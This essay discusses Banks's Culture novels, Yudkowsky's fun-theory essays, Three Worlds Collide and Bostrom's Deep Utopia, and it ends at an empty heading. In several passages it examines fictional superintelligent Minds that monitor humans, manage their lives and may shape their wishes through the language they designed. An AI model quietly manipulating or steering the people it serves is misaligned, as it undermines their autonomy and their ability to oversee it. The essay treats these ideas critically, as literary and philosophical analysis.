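Banks told Roberts he hoped the novel made it obvious how "horrified and guilty" the Culture feels about the civil war. But he also has the Culture send a machine assassin to Chel, designed to spread terror, which kills two of the plotters gruesomely. Despite its guilt, the Culture uses fear to control the people it has wronged.

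### Can statistics justify interference?

Banks accepted that the Culture makes mistakes, but thought it could answer the charge that its interference was arrogant. "They can prove interference works," he said in *In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* (2008), so it would be wrong to do nothing. He added that the Culture never fiddles the statistics. He did not think the Chelgrian war refuted the case for interference. He told Roberts that no method succeeds every time, and that the Culture adds each failure to its figures, which makes it more cautious. Binder sees such caution in the last novel, *The Hydrogen Sonata*.

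Banks never sets out the proof, but it would have to compare societies that Contact changed with similar ones it left alone. He seems to have realised this. In *The State of the Art*, Contact decides not to help Earth, partly to keep it as a control, although Sma argues for stepping in. The method is sound, but it means letting the wars and famines of the 1970s continue.

The comparison would also be misleading if Contact tended to choose societies that were about to change anyway. Flere-Imsaho tells Gurgeh that the empire of Azad had been ripe to fall for decades. If so, the Culture can take credit for the timing, but perhaps not for everything Azadians gained from the fall.

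Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose that 99 out of 100 interventions each save ten million lives, and the other sets off a war like the Chelgrians' that kills five billion. The successes save 990 million people, so the net loss is about four billion lives despite a 99% success rate. Only a very long record could rule this out. Even after a hundred interventions without a disaster, the risk each time could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

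The Idiran war is harder still to assess, because it happened only once. Balveda and millions of others choose to sleep until the Culture can statistically "prove" that the war was justified (the inverted commas are Banks's). The Culture wakes them centuries later, when it calculates that Idiran expansion would probably have killed more people than the war did. Balveda kills herself a few months afterwards. The calculation depends on the winners' guess about what the Idirans would have done if nobody had fought them, and it came far too late to help anyone decide whether to fight.

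Contact and the Minds collect the data and decide what counts as harm. Other Minds could check their work, which is a real safeguard because Minds often disagree. But they share the Culture's values, so they might all overlook the same harms, such as the loss of a religion that none of them respects. They also can't check what they don't know about. In *Excession*, a few Minds kept their plot against the Affront secret from most of the others.

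The societies the Culture intervenes in cannot check what it is doing. Intervention often depends on secrecy, since Nicosar would hardly have let Gurgeh play if he had known the purpose of the visit. Although these societies can refuse to join the Culture, they cannot refuse an intervention they don't know about. Only a civilisation with comparable technology has much chance of keeping the Culture out.

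Banks was not always comfortable with the statistical defence. Answering readers' questions in SFX's *From The Archives* (2010), he said he did not accept that anyone ever has to do bad things to achieve good ones. He gave the example of the Soviet gulags, where many of those in charge had at first believed they were building a better society. He regretted that Special Circumstances breaks this principle. If bad means are never acceptable, no number of lives saved can excuse blackmailing Gurgeh. Yet in the same year Banks described Zakalwe's work to Roberts as "dirty but justified".

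### Does the Culture exist in order to spread?

Banks also defended the Culture by saying that it has nothing to gain. He told Wilson that it wants no resources or markets, only "some peace of mind", and contrasted it with companies such as Halliburton. In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath treats this desire for peace of mind as the reason the Culture spreads.

Heath starts from the idea that cultures have usually spread because they helped societies work. People imitated the Romans, for example, because Roman ways had sustained a great empire. If technology solves every practical problem, a culture no longer has to be useful, and the cultures that win are the ones best at getting copied. He compares them to chain letters, which survive because people pass them on, whether or not they do any good.

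The Culture attracts people with pleasure and freedom. But Heath argues that people who can choose anything have no firm basis for choosing one life over another, and that many resolve this by bringing freedom to others. Contact gives them a purpose and spreads their way of life. He thinks this explains why the Culture fought so hard against the Idirans, who had expected such a pleasure-loving society to give in. Victory for either side would have destroyed the belief that gave the other's life meaning.

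Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. He compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species by force, and says Banks tricks readers into sympathising with them. He finds support in *Use of Weapons*. In that novel, Beychae suspects the Culture of believing "that every civilization should be run by its machines" and adds that fewer people want that.

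This explains the war well, but it poorly explains how the Culture behaves the rest of the time. According to Banks, the Culture generally does not encourage immigration because it looks too much like disguised colonialism, and Contact tries not to turn other societies into miniature Cultures. The Culture let the Idirans go their own way after defeating them. Norman, citing *Excession*, notes that the Culture occupies only about 5% of each region of the galaxy, though it has had thousands of years to expand.

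Heath could reply that the Culture spreads its values rather than its membership, but by that standard any society that gives up slavery or torture would count as a copy of the Culture. A commenter on his essay objected that the Borg comparison fits every society, since they all try to pass on their ways.

Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. Someone may become a doctor to feel useful and still cure patients. The motive matters more when nobody can examine the patients, and an outsider asked to trust the Culture's statistics is in roughly this position.

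### Intervention by a liberal utopia

Chris Brown, a scholar of international relations, is more sympathetic. In "Special Circumstances: Intervention by a Liberal Utopia", an essay Norman discusses, Brown accepts that the Culture's missions resemble Western military interventions in some ways. But he concludes that the Culture represents the best of what Banks thought the West could become if nothing were scarce, rather than the West itself.

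*Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (Brown 2012) compares the missions to humanitarian intervention and to the Responsibility to Protect. UN members endorsed this doctrine in 2005. It allows other states to act through the Security Council when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. The Culture intervenes at a much lower threshold. The rulers of Azad might have met the UN's threshold, but a quarrel about planets and machines like the one in *Use of Weapons* would not. Special Circumstances also doesn't need permission from anything like a Security Council.

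Brown also observes that the Minds are effectively omnipotent in dealing with primitive societies, and that their agents are invulnerable. He complains that this limits the plots, but it also removes a restraint on intervention. A government that sends troops abroad risks their lives and may lose the next election. The Culture can misjudge a society like the Chelgrians' and hardly suffer for it, unless someone like Quilan succeeds in taking revenge.

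Banks thought that societies short of utopia could sometimes be right to intervene. Norman quotes his friend Ken MacLeod as saying that Banks opposed every war the British state fought in his lifetime except NATO's war over Kosovo. The governments that fought it had ordinary interests and no statistical proof that it would work.

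## Whether humans in the Culture still matter

The Culture's people help other societies partly to avoid feeling useless, but the Minds could do nearly all of that work without them. The Minds could also fight the Culture's wars and compose its music. Many readers who would gladly accept the long life and free housing still wonder whether anything a human does there makes a difference.

### The complaint inside the novels

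Banks raised the problem himself in the first Culture book, *Consider Phlebas*, through its main character, Horza. Early in the book, Horza tells Balveda, a captured Culture agent, why he sides with the Idirans. Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018) quotes the speech, in which he says he doesn't care how many people the Idirans kill, because they are on the side of "boring, old-fashioned biological life". He tells her, "You're ruled by your machines," and calls the Culture an evolutionary dead end. In another passage, reproduced in SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas*, he predicts that the Minds will one day notice how wasteful the Culture's humans are.

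Fal 'Ngeestra, a Culture woman whose hunches are good enough that the machines consult her, sees a weakness in Horza's position. Somebody designed his species for war, and she suspects that he hates himself for being manufactured. But she also guesses that the Minds feel contempt for people like her, so she isn't sure he is wrong about them.

His prediction has not come true in *Look to Windward*, set eight hundred years later. Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes* records a speech in which the Hub of Masaq' promises to protect its inhabitants for as long as they need it, and to die for them if necessary. The prediction fails only because Banks decided that it should. The Hub's affection is also a keeper's, since it calls its inhabitants "this quaint circle of fragile little bodies".

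Ziller, the exiled Chelgrian composer listening to that speech, doubts that anyone on Masaq' does anything worthwhile. People there raft down rivers of lava for fun. Abigail Nussbaum's review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) describes how Ziller and Kabe, another alien resident, keep asking what such dangers are worth. The Hub could snatch a rafter to safety instantly. Rafters who have stored a copy of their mind would wake up in a new body if they died, which looks like cheating, while those who haven't are risking death for nothing.

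In *Look to Windward*, Ziller is just as scornful of Culture people who travel. He says they hope to find a fulfilment at their destination that they feel they deserve but have never come close to. He later complains that the Culture's people have removed every natural threat from their lives and then recreated false versions of the same terrors. Kabe replies that this is like criticising someone for owning both an umbrella and a shower, and that the important thing is being able to choose.

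Critics of the Culture can also cite Banks's own description of the humans on its starships as somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". But Banks was writing only about ships, and he said the same of the drones on board, which are machines about as intelligent as humans. The real division in the Culture is between the Minds and everyone else, and not, as Horza believes, between living things and machines.

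Despite all this, Banks said yes when asked whether he would like to live in the Culture, and called it "my secular heaven", according to The New Atlantis.

### Yudkowsky's case against the Minds

In *Amputation of Destiny* (December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that the Minds spoil the Culture for its humans simply by being there. The essay belongs to a series on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a very long, very safe life worth living. He wanted to reach people who reject a much longer life because they can't imagine being happy in the future. He considered the Culture the best utopia he knew.

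His first complaints are that life in the Culture has too little challenge and novelty. He thinks a good life needs problems that stretch people's abilities and experiences that teach them something new. The Culture has extraordinarily complicated games, but their results have no lasting effect on a player's life. Life outside the games is neither very difficult nor very surprising, so people have little reason to be curious about their own future.

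People in the Culture don't live by their own strength. When they want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it, never telling them to work it out for themselves. They therefore have little reason to become more capable, and they don't seem to get smarter as they age. Yudkowsky thinks they should obviously grow into Minds over time. Instead they choose to die after about four hundred years, and he suspects that this choice and their lack of growth are related.

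Banks's essay partly answers this. Some citizens have their personalities copied into AIs before they die, and in earlier eras many people linked themselves closely to machines. This is out of fashion in the period of the novels, but nobody forbids it. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people who want to become something greater leave by Subliming, so those who remain like being human. Yudkowsky rejected this because he thought Banks had added Subliming later, and that the earlier books no longer made sense as a result. If becoming vastly more intelligent was so easy, he asked, why didn't the Culture or the Idirans do it to win their war? Another reader answered that those who Sublime stop caring about wars.

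Yudkowsky's main objection is that the Minds take over the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help Aslan overthrow the White Witch and free Narnia, but he gathered the army before they arrived, and he is the one who defeats her. Yudkowsky says "this story has an extra lion," because without Aslan the children could have led the army and won the victory themselves.

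The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the children could supply anything Narnia lost with Aslan, whereas the Culture would lose the machines that run it. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and says that anyone who defends the Minds because the Culture's wealth depends on them is admitting that they are a necessary evil. He asks readers whether they would still want somebody to create the Minds if they could have the same wealth, health, freedom and long life without them. He expects most people to say no. He thinks this answer is highly informative, though not conclusive, because we have only our own preferences from which to construct the future.

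He also attacks Banks's claim that good works are the Culture's only justification for its life of pleasure. He argues that if that life is good enough, it needs no outside justification, and if it isn't, the Culture should change it. Helping victims cannot give life a lasting purpose, because one day there may be no victims left, and until then the Minds could rescue them faster without human help.

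### A superintelligence that is nobody

Yudkowsky's future still includes superintelligence, but he wants the first one to be nonsentient, meaning that it has no experiences and is not a person. It could then solve problems without becoming a character in anyone's story.

Yudkowsky has other reasons for wanting a superintelligence that isn't a person. A powerful AI that tried to predict people might simulate them in such detail that the simulations were conscious, and might then create and delete them in vast numbers. Preventing this requires a test that can identify computations that are definitely not people. Yudkowsky thinks designing one superintelligence that isn't a person would probably be easier than finding a general test. Creating a new kind of conscious mind is also irreversible. He did not think he had the right to do it on behalf of the six billion people then alive, especially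 if the new mind might decide that humanity's time was over.

Humans would then grow more intelligent at whatever pace made for a good life, and decide later whether to fill the galaxy with Minds. People born after that could start out as Minds, or have emotions that let them live beside greater beings without feeling overshadowed. For people with ordinary human emotions, he says, someone must either keep superintelligences out of their affairs or change those emotions.

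Building AI without consciousness would do less to preserve a role for people than it seems. A machine with no inner life that cured every disease and wrote better symphonies than Ziller would not be a rival hero, but it would leave doctors and composers with as little to do as a conscious machine would. To preserve a role for them, it would have to hold back and let them do things themselves, even badly. A conscious Mind could do the same, so restraint would protect human effort whether or not the machine was conscious.

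### Should a good future be comfortable?

One of Yudkowsky's next essays, *Eutopia is Scary*, makes it harder to trust anyone's dislike of the Culture, including his own. He uses "eutopia" for a future that really is good. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but much of what he saw would amaze, disgust and frighten him. A future better than the present should do the same to us. Writers usually make their utopias reassuring, and Yudkowsky thinks this is why they are so dull.

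He tested the idea by inventing a better world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good change that offended him, he added it. For example, people there hide textbooks and consider it rude to talk about science in public, because learning the answers from others spoils the pleasure of discovery, like being told the end of a film. He had always loved the openness of science, yet he began to find this world more attractive than his serious proposals. He wondered whether those proposals had mainly been good news for people who live in constant danger of death.

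Yudkowsky's test counts against the Culture in one respect, since freedom from illness, poverty and bosses is what a tired modern reader would ask for. But the rule of the Minds offends many readers, and Franklin's example suggests that we should not rely too heavily on that reaction. People who had grown up with Minds might find our wish to be in charge as odd as we find the old belief in the divine right of kings. Yudkowsky adds that an idea isn't right just because it shocks. His test can make readers doubt their first reaction, but they need other reasons to decide whether the rule of the Minds is good.

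### Do humans need the Minds?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* thought he had overlooked how much humans need protecting from each other. One argued that people who craved power had brought down every human civilisation so far, and that only something like the Minds could stop them. That is a good reason to have a guardian, and the Culture uses its machines that way. But the guardian need not be a person, and Yudkowsky's unconscious machine could do the job. The objection therefore applies only to a future without superintelligence, which he did not propose.

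The same reader thought the Minds would also have a use for humans because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even if one country makes everything more efficiently than another, both can gain from trade when the weaker one specialises in what it does least badly. Another reader pointed out that this fails if humans use up resources that could support more Minds. He supposed that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. Two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human could produce only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. On these figures, the Minds would have no economic reason to keep humans. People in the Culture are safe because the Minds like them and resources are plentiful.

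A commenter called Zubon found a more serious problem with Yudkowsky's remedy. If humans can grow into Minds, at least one person among six billion will want to do it immediately. That person could then make everybody else's efforts pointless, as the Minds do in the novels. To prevent this, someone would have to forbid people to become cleverer until their neighbours were ready. Yudkowsky replied that a single governing superintelligence could separate people who grow too fast from everyone else, and could run minds at different speeds so that the slower ones didn't fall behind.

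Another reader objected that different speeds would split society into groups that could hardly talk to each other, and that people would still feel pressure to race. Either way, the machine would decide how quickly everybody could grow, which would be closer control over human development than Banks gives the Hub of Masaq'. Zubon's objection shows that Yudkowsky's alternative would also need a very powerful ruler, though Yudkowsky may still be right about what the Culture lacks.

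### Can a life be good if nobody needs it?

Several of his readers didn't see why they had to be main characters. One said that when a tap breaks we call a plumber without agonising about our self-reliance. Another, luzr, said he wouldn't be the main character in any version of the future, so he would be happy just to hear the story, and that he would definitely want somebody to create Minds, for the sake of diversity.

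Yudkowsky objects to having far greater minds close by, competing at the same things as him, but he doesn't claim that a good life requires being the best. He believes the universe is so large that such minds already exist somewhere, and this doesn't trouble him. The distinction has some merit. A Sunday footballer can enjoy the game even though professionals exist, but might give up if they joined in every week.

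The Minds, however, are often polite enough not to join in. Ziller asks the Hub why he should write a symphony if a Mind could write one just as good. The Hub tells him to think like a mountaineer. Some climbers struggle for days to reach a summit and find people picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted the climb. The Hub adds that it is rather rude to land while people are still climbing, and that those who flew should share their picnic and admire the climbers. It also says that listeners care whether one of their own species wrote the music.

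In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, luzr answered the complaint about challenge well by pointing out that people still play chess against each other, although computers have long been better at it. Another commenter, Julian Morrison, thought the choice in the Culture was between wasting time on obsolete skills as a human and being a "celestial truck driver" as a Mind. luzr replied that people can enjoy obsolete skills, such as sport, art or carving table legs, and that Morrison had merely defined them as worthless.

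Yudkowsky could still say that games have no lasting consequences, but love and bringing up a child do, and his essay discusses neither. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), Alan Jacobs shows that the Culture cannot supply everything its people want from each other. Gurgeh longs for a woman who isn't interested in him, and no simulation of her would do. He cares so much about winning that he cheats against an adolescent girl. Anyone on Masaq' could experience the premiere of Ziller's new symphony in perfect virtual reality, but people want so much to be in the stadium that they invite guests they can't stand to dinner, and even agree to go camping, in exchange for tickets.

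Such things matter to the people involved, and a Mind can't do them on anyone's behalf. But they don't answer the larger part of Yudkowsky's complaint, because he also wants humans to shape the future of the galaxy. Whether someone misses that role seems to depend on temperament. Robin Hanson commented on the essay that Yudkowsky was merely stating his own intuitions, which differed from those of many readers and probably even more from most people's. Yudkowsky asked what other kind of argument he could give about what is fun. But if the thought experiment is supposed to reveal what people want, answers like luzr's count as much as his.

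One reader suggested satisfying everyone's wish to be important by creating many new people who care little about status, so that everyone already alive could feel exceptional among them. CelestAI creates custom friends for people for much the same purpose. Someone who wanted to earn admiration might feel cheated on finding out that their audience had been chosen in advance.

### Bostrom on purpose in a solved world

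Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what purpose people could have once technology had solved every practical problem. Bostrom points out that people would lose their reasons for much unpaid activity as well as their paid work. They exercise to be fit and study to know things, but those reasons would disappear if a pill could make them fit and a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains. He calls this deep redundancy, and the loss of paid work alone shallow redundancy.

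Pleasure and rich experience would remain, along with activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes to have something to aim at. In golf, for example, the aim is to get a ball into a hole by hitting it with a club, so having a machine carry the ball there wouldn't achieve it.

Bostrom also looks for purposes that people would not have to invent. Someone you love may want you in particular to do something. A promise, or a tradition that requires a person to take part, can give you a similar reason. A machine could do what you promised to do, but then you would not have kept your promise. The Hub's remark about Ziller's listeners fits this well. If they want music by a living composer, Ziller has a reason to write it even if a Mind could write equally good music.

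This answers the fear of being useless better than the Culture's good works do. A human aid worker becomes unnecessary as soon as a machine can deliver food faster, because famine victims don't care who brings it, but a friend may care very much who comes to visit. Such purposes are modest, though, and would disappoint anyone who, like Yudkowsky, hopes that humans will decide what becomes of the galaxy.

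### Watched, managed or free?

Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, suspects that the Minds have also shaped what the Culture's humans want. He enjoys "oppositional reading", deliberately interpreting a novel against its obvious meaning, so his essay is partly a game. *Re-examining Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels as Dystopian AI Governance*, a summary posted by ibobev, quotes him as calling the Culture a surveillance state, but the phrase isn't in his essay. When Boris the Brave mentions monitoring, he means that the Minds watch each other. His argument about humans concerns manipulation.

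There is still a case for the label. Everyone carries a terminal, a device for talking to the local Mind, and Gurgeh says this makes it hard to get away with anything. Heath compares slap-drones to the ankle bracelets that courts already use, and thinks the prospect of lifelong supervision would deter people from crime. But unlike a police state, the Culture doesn't use what it knows to punish dissent. Jacobs also notes that citizens can tell the Minds to stop listening to their conversations, and that the Minds appear to obey. Citizens have no way to check whether they do, however.

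Boris the Brave argues that the Minds control the Culture's population, probably by altering its genes. He points to how alike its people are. Even Gurgeh, supposedly a rare misfit, shares nearly all their values, and people like him are common on Earth. The Culture also seems to have no sociopaths, so it has to hire outsiders when it needs one.

Some of this is mistaken. Banks writes in his essay that the Culture's own citizens include megalomaniacs and violent people, and that Special Circumstances employs a few of the Culture's misfits. One reader of the essay cited the long quarrel over the cable cars on Masaq' as evidence of real disagreement. If the Minds did remove a tendency to sociopathy before birth, many parents would regard the change as medicine.

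The birth rate is better evidence. Any citizen could presumably use the Culture's technology to raise thousands of children and teach them to do the same. If one person's descendants doubled in number every thirty years, they would outnumber the Culture's thirty trillion people in about 1,350 years, and the Culture has existed for some nine thousand. Unless none of those trillions ever wanted to do this, something must have stopped them. The Minds could have done so without genetic manipulation, by refusing to provide the room. Either way, Banks's statement that nothing in the Culture is compulsory would leave out at least one limit.

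Boris the Brave concludes that the Minds treat humans more like pets than independent agents. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, one commenter compared the humans to a beloved family dog, which gets comfort, kindness and medical care it could never have invented, but has very little control over anything. But Culture citizens have important freedoms that a dog lacks. They can refuse medical treatment, and those who opposed the Idiran war left with their ships and Orbitals.

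Another commenter accepted that humans had lost power and thought they were better off for it. He said that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would rather let the program Stockfish choose the moves. This is sensible when everyone agrees on the aim, as they do in chess, where the program has no part in setting it. The Minds, however, have firm opinions about what makes a good life and a good galaxy.

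Nussbaum thinks humans do set some of the Culture's aims. On her reading of *Look to Windward*, they want the Culture to interfere in other societies because it gives their lives flavour, much as lava rafting does. The Minds carry out the policy to please them, and must live with the memory of the dead long after the humans have stopped thinking about them. Humans seem to have less influence through their own actions. The one citizen who learns of the plot against Masaq' and sets out to stop it dies almost at once, and his effort changes nothing.

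The Minds also influence those wishes through Marain, the language they designed. Banks told Roberts that the Culture wanted a language free of cultural bias that would also encourage people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and admitted that this meant it wasn't neutral at all. In *The Player of Games*, the drone Flere-Imsaho has been warned that Culture people tend to change when they go a long time without speaking Marain, and it watches Gurgeh pick up harsher attitudes from the empire's language. According to Jacobs, Gurgeh starts to play the game in the Culture's style only after he has spoken Marain again for some time.

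The drone suspects that Marain is overrated, and not everyone in the Culture speaks it. Human parents and teachers also try to pass on their values, and few people would call that tyranny. But parents and teachers die, and their pupils can then teach something else, whereas Minds outlive the people they educate. Ten thousand years after inventing Marain, the Minds still think highly of it.

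## Three Worlds Collide and the offer to end suffering

If the Minds reshape what people in the Culture want, they do it slowly and never announce it. The aliens in Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, by contrast, tell humanity exactly what they intend to change and what they will give in return. The story has no AI, so the offer comes from aliens, and the humans have no superintelligence to solve their dilemma for them. Its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (2009), explains that AI and nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology worked only partly, yet people survived and learned to travel between stars through wormholes called starlines, an outcome Yudkowsky calls impossible.

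### A species that eats its children

A research ship from the human colony of Huygens goes to investigate an exploded star and finds an alien ship. The aliens greet the crew by sending an enormous archive, and the crew learn from it that the aliens eat nearly all their own children. A parent may have a hundred, and only one survives. The children are about as developed as human preteens, and they talk, play and run away from the adults. The ship's engineer works out that a swallowed child's brain takes about a month to break down, and that the child is probably in a lot of pain during that time.

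The crew's psychologist reconstructs how this became the aliens' morality. Their ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept all of a tribe's young in one pen. Each parent gained by adding more children to the pen, but there was never enough food, so the tribe did better if the adults killed most of the children and fed the rest well. Adults therefore punished any parent who hid a child or showed mercy. As the species evolved, the emotions behind this rule also came to support honour and friendship. Their word for "good" means eating children, and their word for "wrong" also means mercy. They now have the technology to give birth to one child at a time but refuse to use it.

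The Babyeaters, as the crew call them, are honourable in other ways. They have had no wars since they adopted the scientific method, although its supporters killed everybody else in their last war. They leave their ship undefended beside a stronger human one. They also write a long treatise arguing that humans should eat their own children to speed up human evolution. The Babyeaters were eating their young millions of years before they had heard of evolution, and the crew notice that they have never tried to speed up their own evolution by having thousands of children instead of hundreds.

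Some of the crew want to invade and rescue the children. But nobody can say what to do when those children grow up and want to eat their own children. If humans altered them to have only one child at a time, they would loathe themselves for having none to eat. The other options are to exterminate the species, keep the adults in prison forever on suicide watch, or do nothing.

Akon, the ship's commander, refuses to fire on aliens who have not fired on him. He sees the encounter as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

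### The same complaint about humans

A third ship arrives, and its crew introduce themselves as the "Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People". The Superhappies store thoughts and genes in the same medium, so they share thoughts by having sex. They have removed their own bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. They feel what others feel, and news of the Babyeaters' children leaves all but three of the crew unable to work. One of the three, the Lady 3rd, tells Akon that human suffering hurts her people too and asks humanity to end it.

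Akon answers that her people suffer when others suffer, so they must also believe that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. She says they merely have a general ability to share feelings and never bothered to exclude pain from it. They had not expected to meet a species that could travel through space but had not cured its own suffering. If they met a species they couldn't cure, they would replace their sympathetic pain with an urge to help.

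Akon then objects that humans have chosen to live with pain. The Lady 3rd replies that choice matters less to her people than to his, and that human children have not chosen to live with pain. A hurt child does not think about what pain means and only wants it to stop. The crew had reasoned the same way about the Babyeaters' children. Akon later wonders why doctors in his own society only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger.

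In the comments on the third part, *The Super Happy People* (2009), one reader thought Akon had missed a better answer. The Lady 3rd would rather not alter her own sympathy. Akon could similarly have said that humans keep pain because they don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. The Lady 3rd's surprise at their reluctance suggests that her people don't yet understand human minds well enough to alter them.

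The humans are in no position to insist. The crew estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as people. The Superhappies' ship is growing by 2% an hour, so it can split in two every 35 hours.

### What each species would change

The Lady 3rd proposes that all three species move part of the way towards each other's values, with compensation for every change.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
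|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Children who flee, scream and object, but become self-aware only after the hunt |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Extra infants, most of whom they eat just before consciousness; the Superhappies' way of sharing thoughts, as a gift |
| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures | Extra infants to eat, as for humans; more complex pleasures; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, but no lying |

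Akon admits the offer is fairer than anything his crew had planned, since they had never thought of compensating the Babyeaters. He believes the Superhappies would have made the same offer if they had been the weaker side. But humans would be eating infants to compensate the Babyeaters for a deal that they are expected to reject and that the Superhappies will then impose by force. The Superhappies also decide how to weigh each species' values against the others'.

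The science fiction writer Peter Watts recommended the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009). He compared it to what Jonathan Swift might have written with a background in game theory, and admired the aliens' biology. Yudkowsky now quotes the comparison on the story's title page, *Three Worlds Collide*, where he also says the story proved "widely popular and widely criticized". Watts wrote his review before the offer and the endings appeared, so it covers neither.

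One of Watts's readers saw little compromise in an offer that required humans to eat their children and gave them art and jokes in return. He asked why the Superhappies, if they could change themselves so deeply, didn't learn to tolerate human pain. In the story, the Lady 3rd has already said that they would do so only for a species they couldn't cure. He also wondered how many mergers they could go through before they stopped being super happy. Another reader pointed out that they would be eating only unconscious infants, and that it was the children's suffering that had horrified them.

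### Two endings

Before Akon answers, his engineer learns from the Babyeaters' archive that an ordinary starship can blow up a star, which also destroys its starlines. Human physicists have been hiding this. The crew could protect humanity by destroying the star where they met the aliens, though they would die too. But this would also cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying. Akon won't allow that, and tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept her offer. Her ship promptly destroys the Babyeater ship, whose crew have rejected the offer.

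In the "Normal Ending", humanity goes through with the agreement. A quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and he expects a higher proportion on Earth. Many parents kill their children as well. The government hides the deaths from the Superhappies, who would have tried to prevent them. The Superhappies have already changed themselves as they promised, and they arrive in ships that all three species would find beautiful. Akon pinches himself to feel pain one last time and boards one of the ships.

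In the "True Ending", the Ship's Confessor stuns Akon and takes command. A Confessor guards the crew's sanity, has sworn never to lead and may use his stunner only on someone who has lost their mind. He admits Akon is sane, but stuns him because Akon would keep his promise. The ship returns to Huygens to blow up its star, which will cut off Earth and the other human worlds while leaving the Superhappies free to reach the Babyeaters. The crew give the colony three hours and 41 minutes' warning. Its president says that is too little to evacuate even a tenth of the children, though eight hours would be enough for everyone. She threatens to destroy the ship unless it waits, but her own Confessor stuns her. The explosion kills the crew and, by the engineer's count, fifteen billion people.

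The names of the endings come from visual novels, Japanese computer games with branching plots. Yudkowsky had already written both endings when he stopped the fifth part with the Confessor drawing his stunner. He told readers that the second ending would become the true one only if somebody suggested it in the comments before he posted the first. Several readers worked out that the crew could destroy Huygens. "True" therefore means that the ending happened in the story's world, not necessarily that it was right, although Yudkowsky did prefer it.

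The Confessor sacrifices fifteen billion lives to protect human nature, but by the story's own figures his choice may save more lives than it takes. If a quarter of humanity would have killed themselves under the agreement, more than fifteen billion would have died in any population above sixty billion. Huygens is only one of many colonies, so humanity's total population could easily be larger than that. The Confessor could not have known this when he acted, and choosing to die is different from being killed by an exploding star. Still, the suicides make it hard to tell whether readers who favour the True Ending object to a life without pain or to the deaths that come before it.

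The True Ending also has humans betray the Superhappies, who had made an honest offer and were prepared to keep it. Akon had refused to attack the Babyeaters because he didn't want humanity to be the first to break the peace, but the Confessor later breaks an agreement.

### Are humans in the same position as the Babyeaters?

The plot contains an argument from symmetry. If humans may change the Babyeaters against their will for their children's sake, it is hard to see why the Superhappies should be forbidden to do the same to humans. A reader can allow both interventions, forbid both, or find a relevant difference between them. Few want to forbid both, because that would abandon the Babyeaters' children.

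The obvious difference is how much the children suffer, since a broken finger hurts far less than a month of being digested. One of Watts's readers thought the Superhappies had overreacted to mild human suffering. Another replied that people judge suffering by what they are used to. Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to someone starving but a hardship to Bill Gates, so humans can't assume that their own scale is right. The first reader answered that the sufferer's experience matters, not the observer's revulsion. This is a better standard, but it only gives a reason to help the Babyeaters' children first, as the Superhappies plan to do. It doesn't show that smaller pains need no remedy.

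Michael Vassar, commenting on *The Super Happy People*, saw a different asymmetry. Humans can see the Superhappies' way of life as perhaps a better expression of their own values, but the Babyeaters don't see human values that way. Someone replied that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too, but think that eating the young matters far more, just as humans think that deciding for themselves matters more than avoiding some pain. Vassar's point may explain why the offer tempts readers, but it doesn't give the humans a reason to refuse it.

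Consent is a stronger difference for adults. Another commenter compared Akon's position to asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia, since some humans would gladly convert but could not agree on everyone else's behalf. The story has whole species bargain with each other, so it leaves out an obvious compromise of removing pain only from adults who ask. Culture citizens can switch off pain without making anyone else do it. But this compromise would not help children. One reader suggested that the Superhappies should invite human infants to leave their parents. Another objected that babies can't understand such a choice, and they are in pain long before they can. Akon's crew also don't consider cats, chimpanzees and dolphins, which have never endorsed suffering either, and a third reader asked why nobody had mentioned them.

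Yudkowsky's own answer comes from the Confessor, who tells Akon that neither alien species gives him any reason to think humanity has gone wrong. The Babyeaters do what is baby-eating and the Superhappies do what is super happy, but neither is trying to find out what is right. On this view, "right" refers to what humans care about when they reason about morality, so aliens who care about something else are not disagreeing with humans about what is right. Humans can therefore condemn child-eating without conceding anything to the Superhappies.

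This stops the symmetry from proving that human morality is arbitrary. But it gives Akon nothing to say to the Lady 3rd, who could accept every word and still want to change him. If the species aren't disagreeing, they can't settle the matter by argument and are left with bargaining or force. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, asks why three such different civilisations all assume that others must adopt their way of life. The plot depends on this assumption, since any of them could otherwise have gone home. Humans and Superhappies at least have a motive, because both find the deaths of the Babyeaters' children unbearable.

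Asking people afterwards whether the change was good for them wouldn't settle the question either. Akon expects the survivors to regret the suicides more once they think like Superhappies, and also to regret not having eaten infants. If a treatment makes people approve of it, their approval is no evidence that it was good for them. The same would be true of any Babyeaters who thanked humans for curing them.

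### Does the plot show that values are complex?

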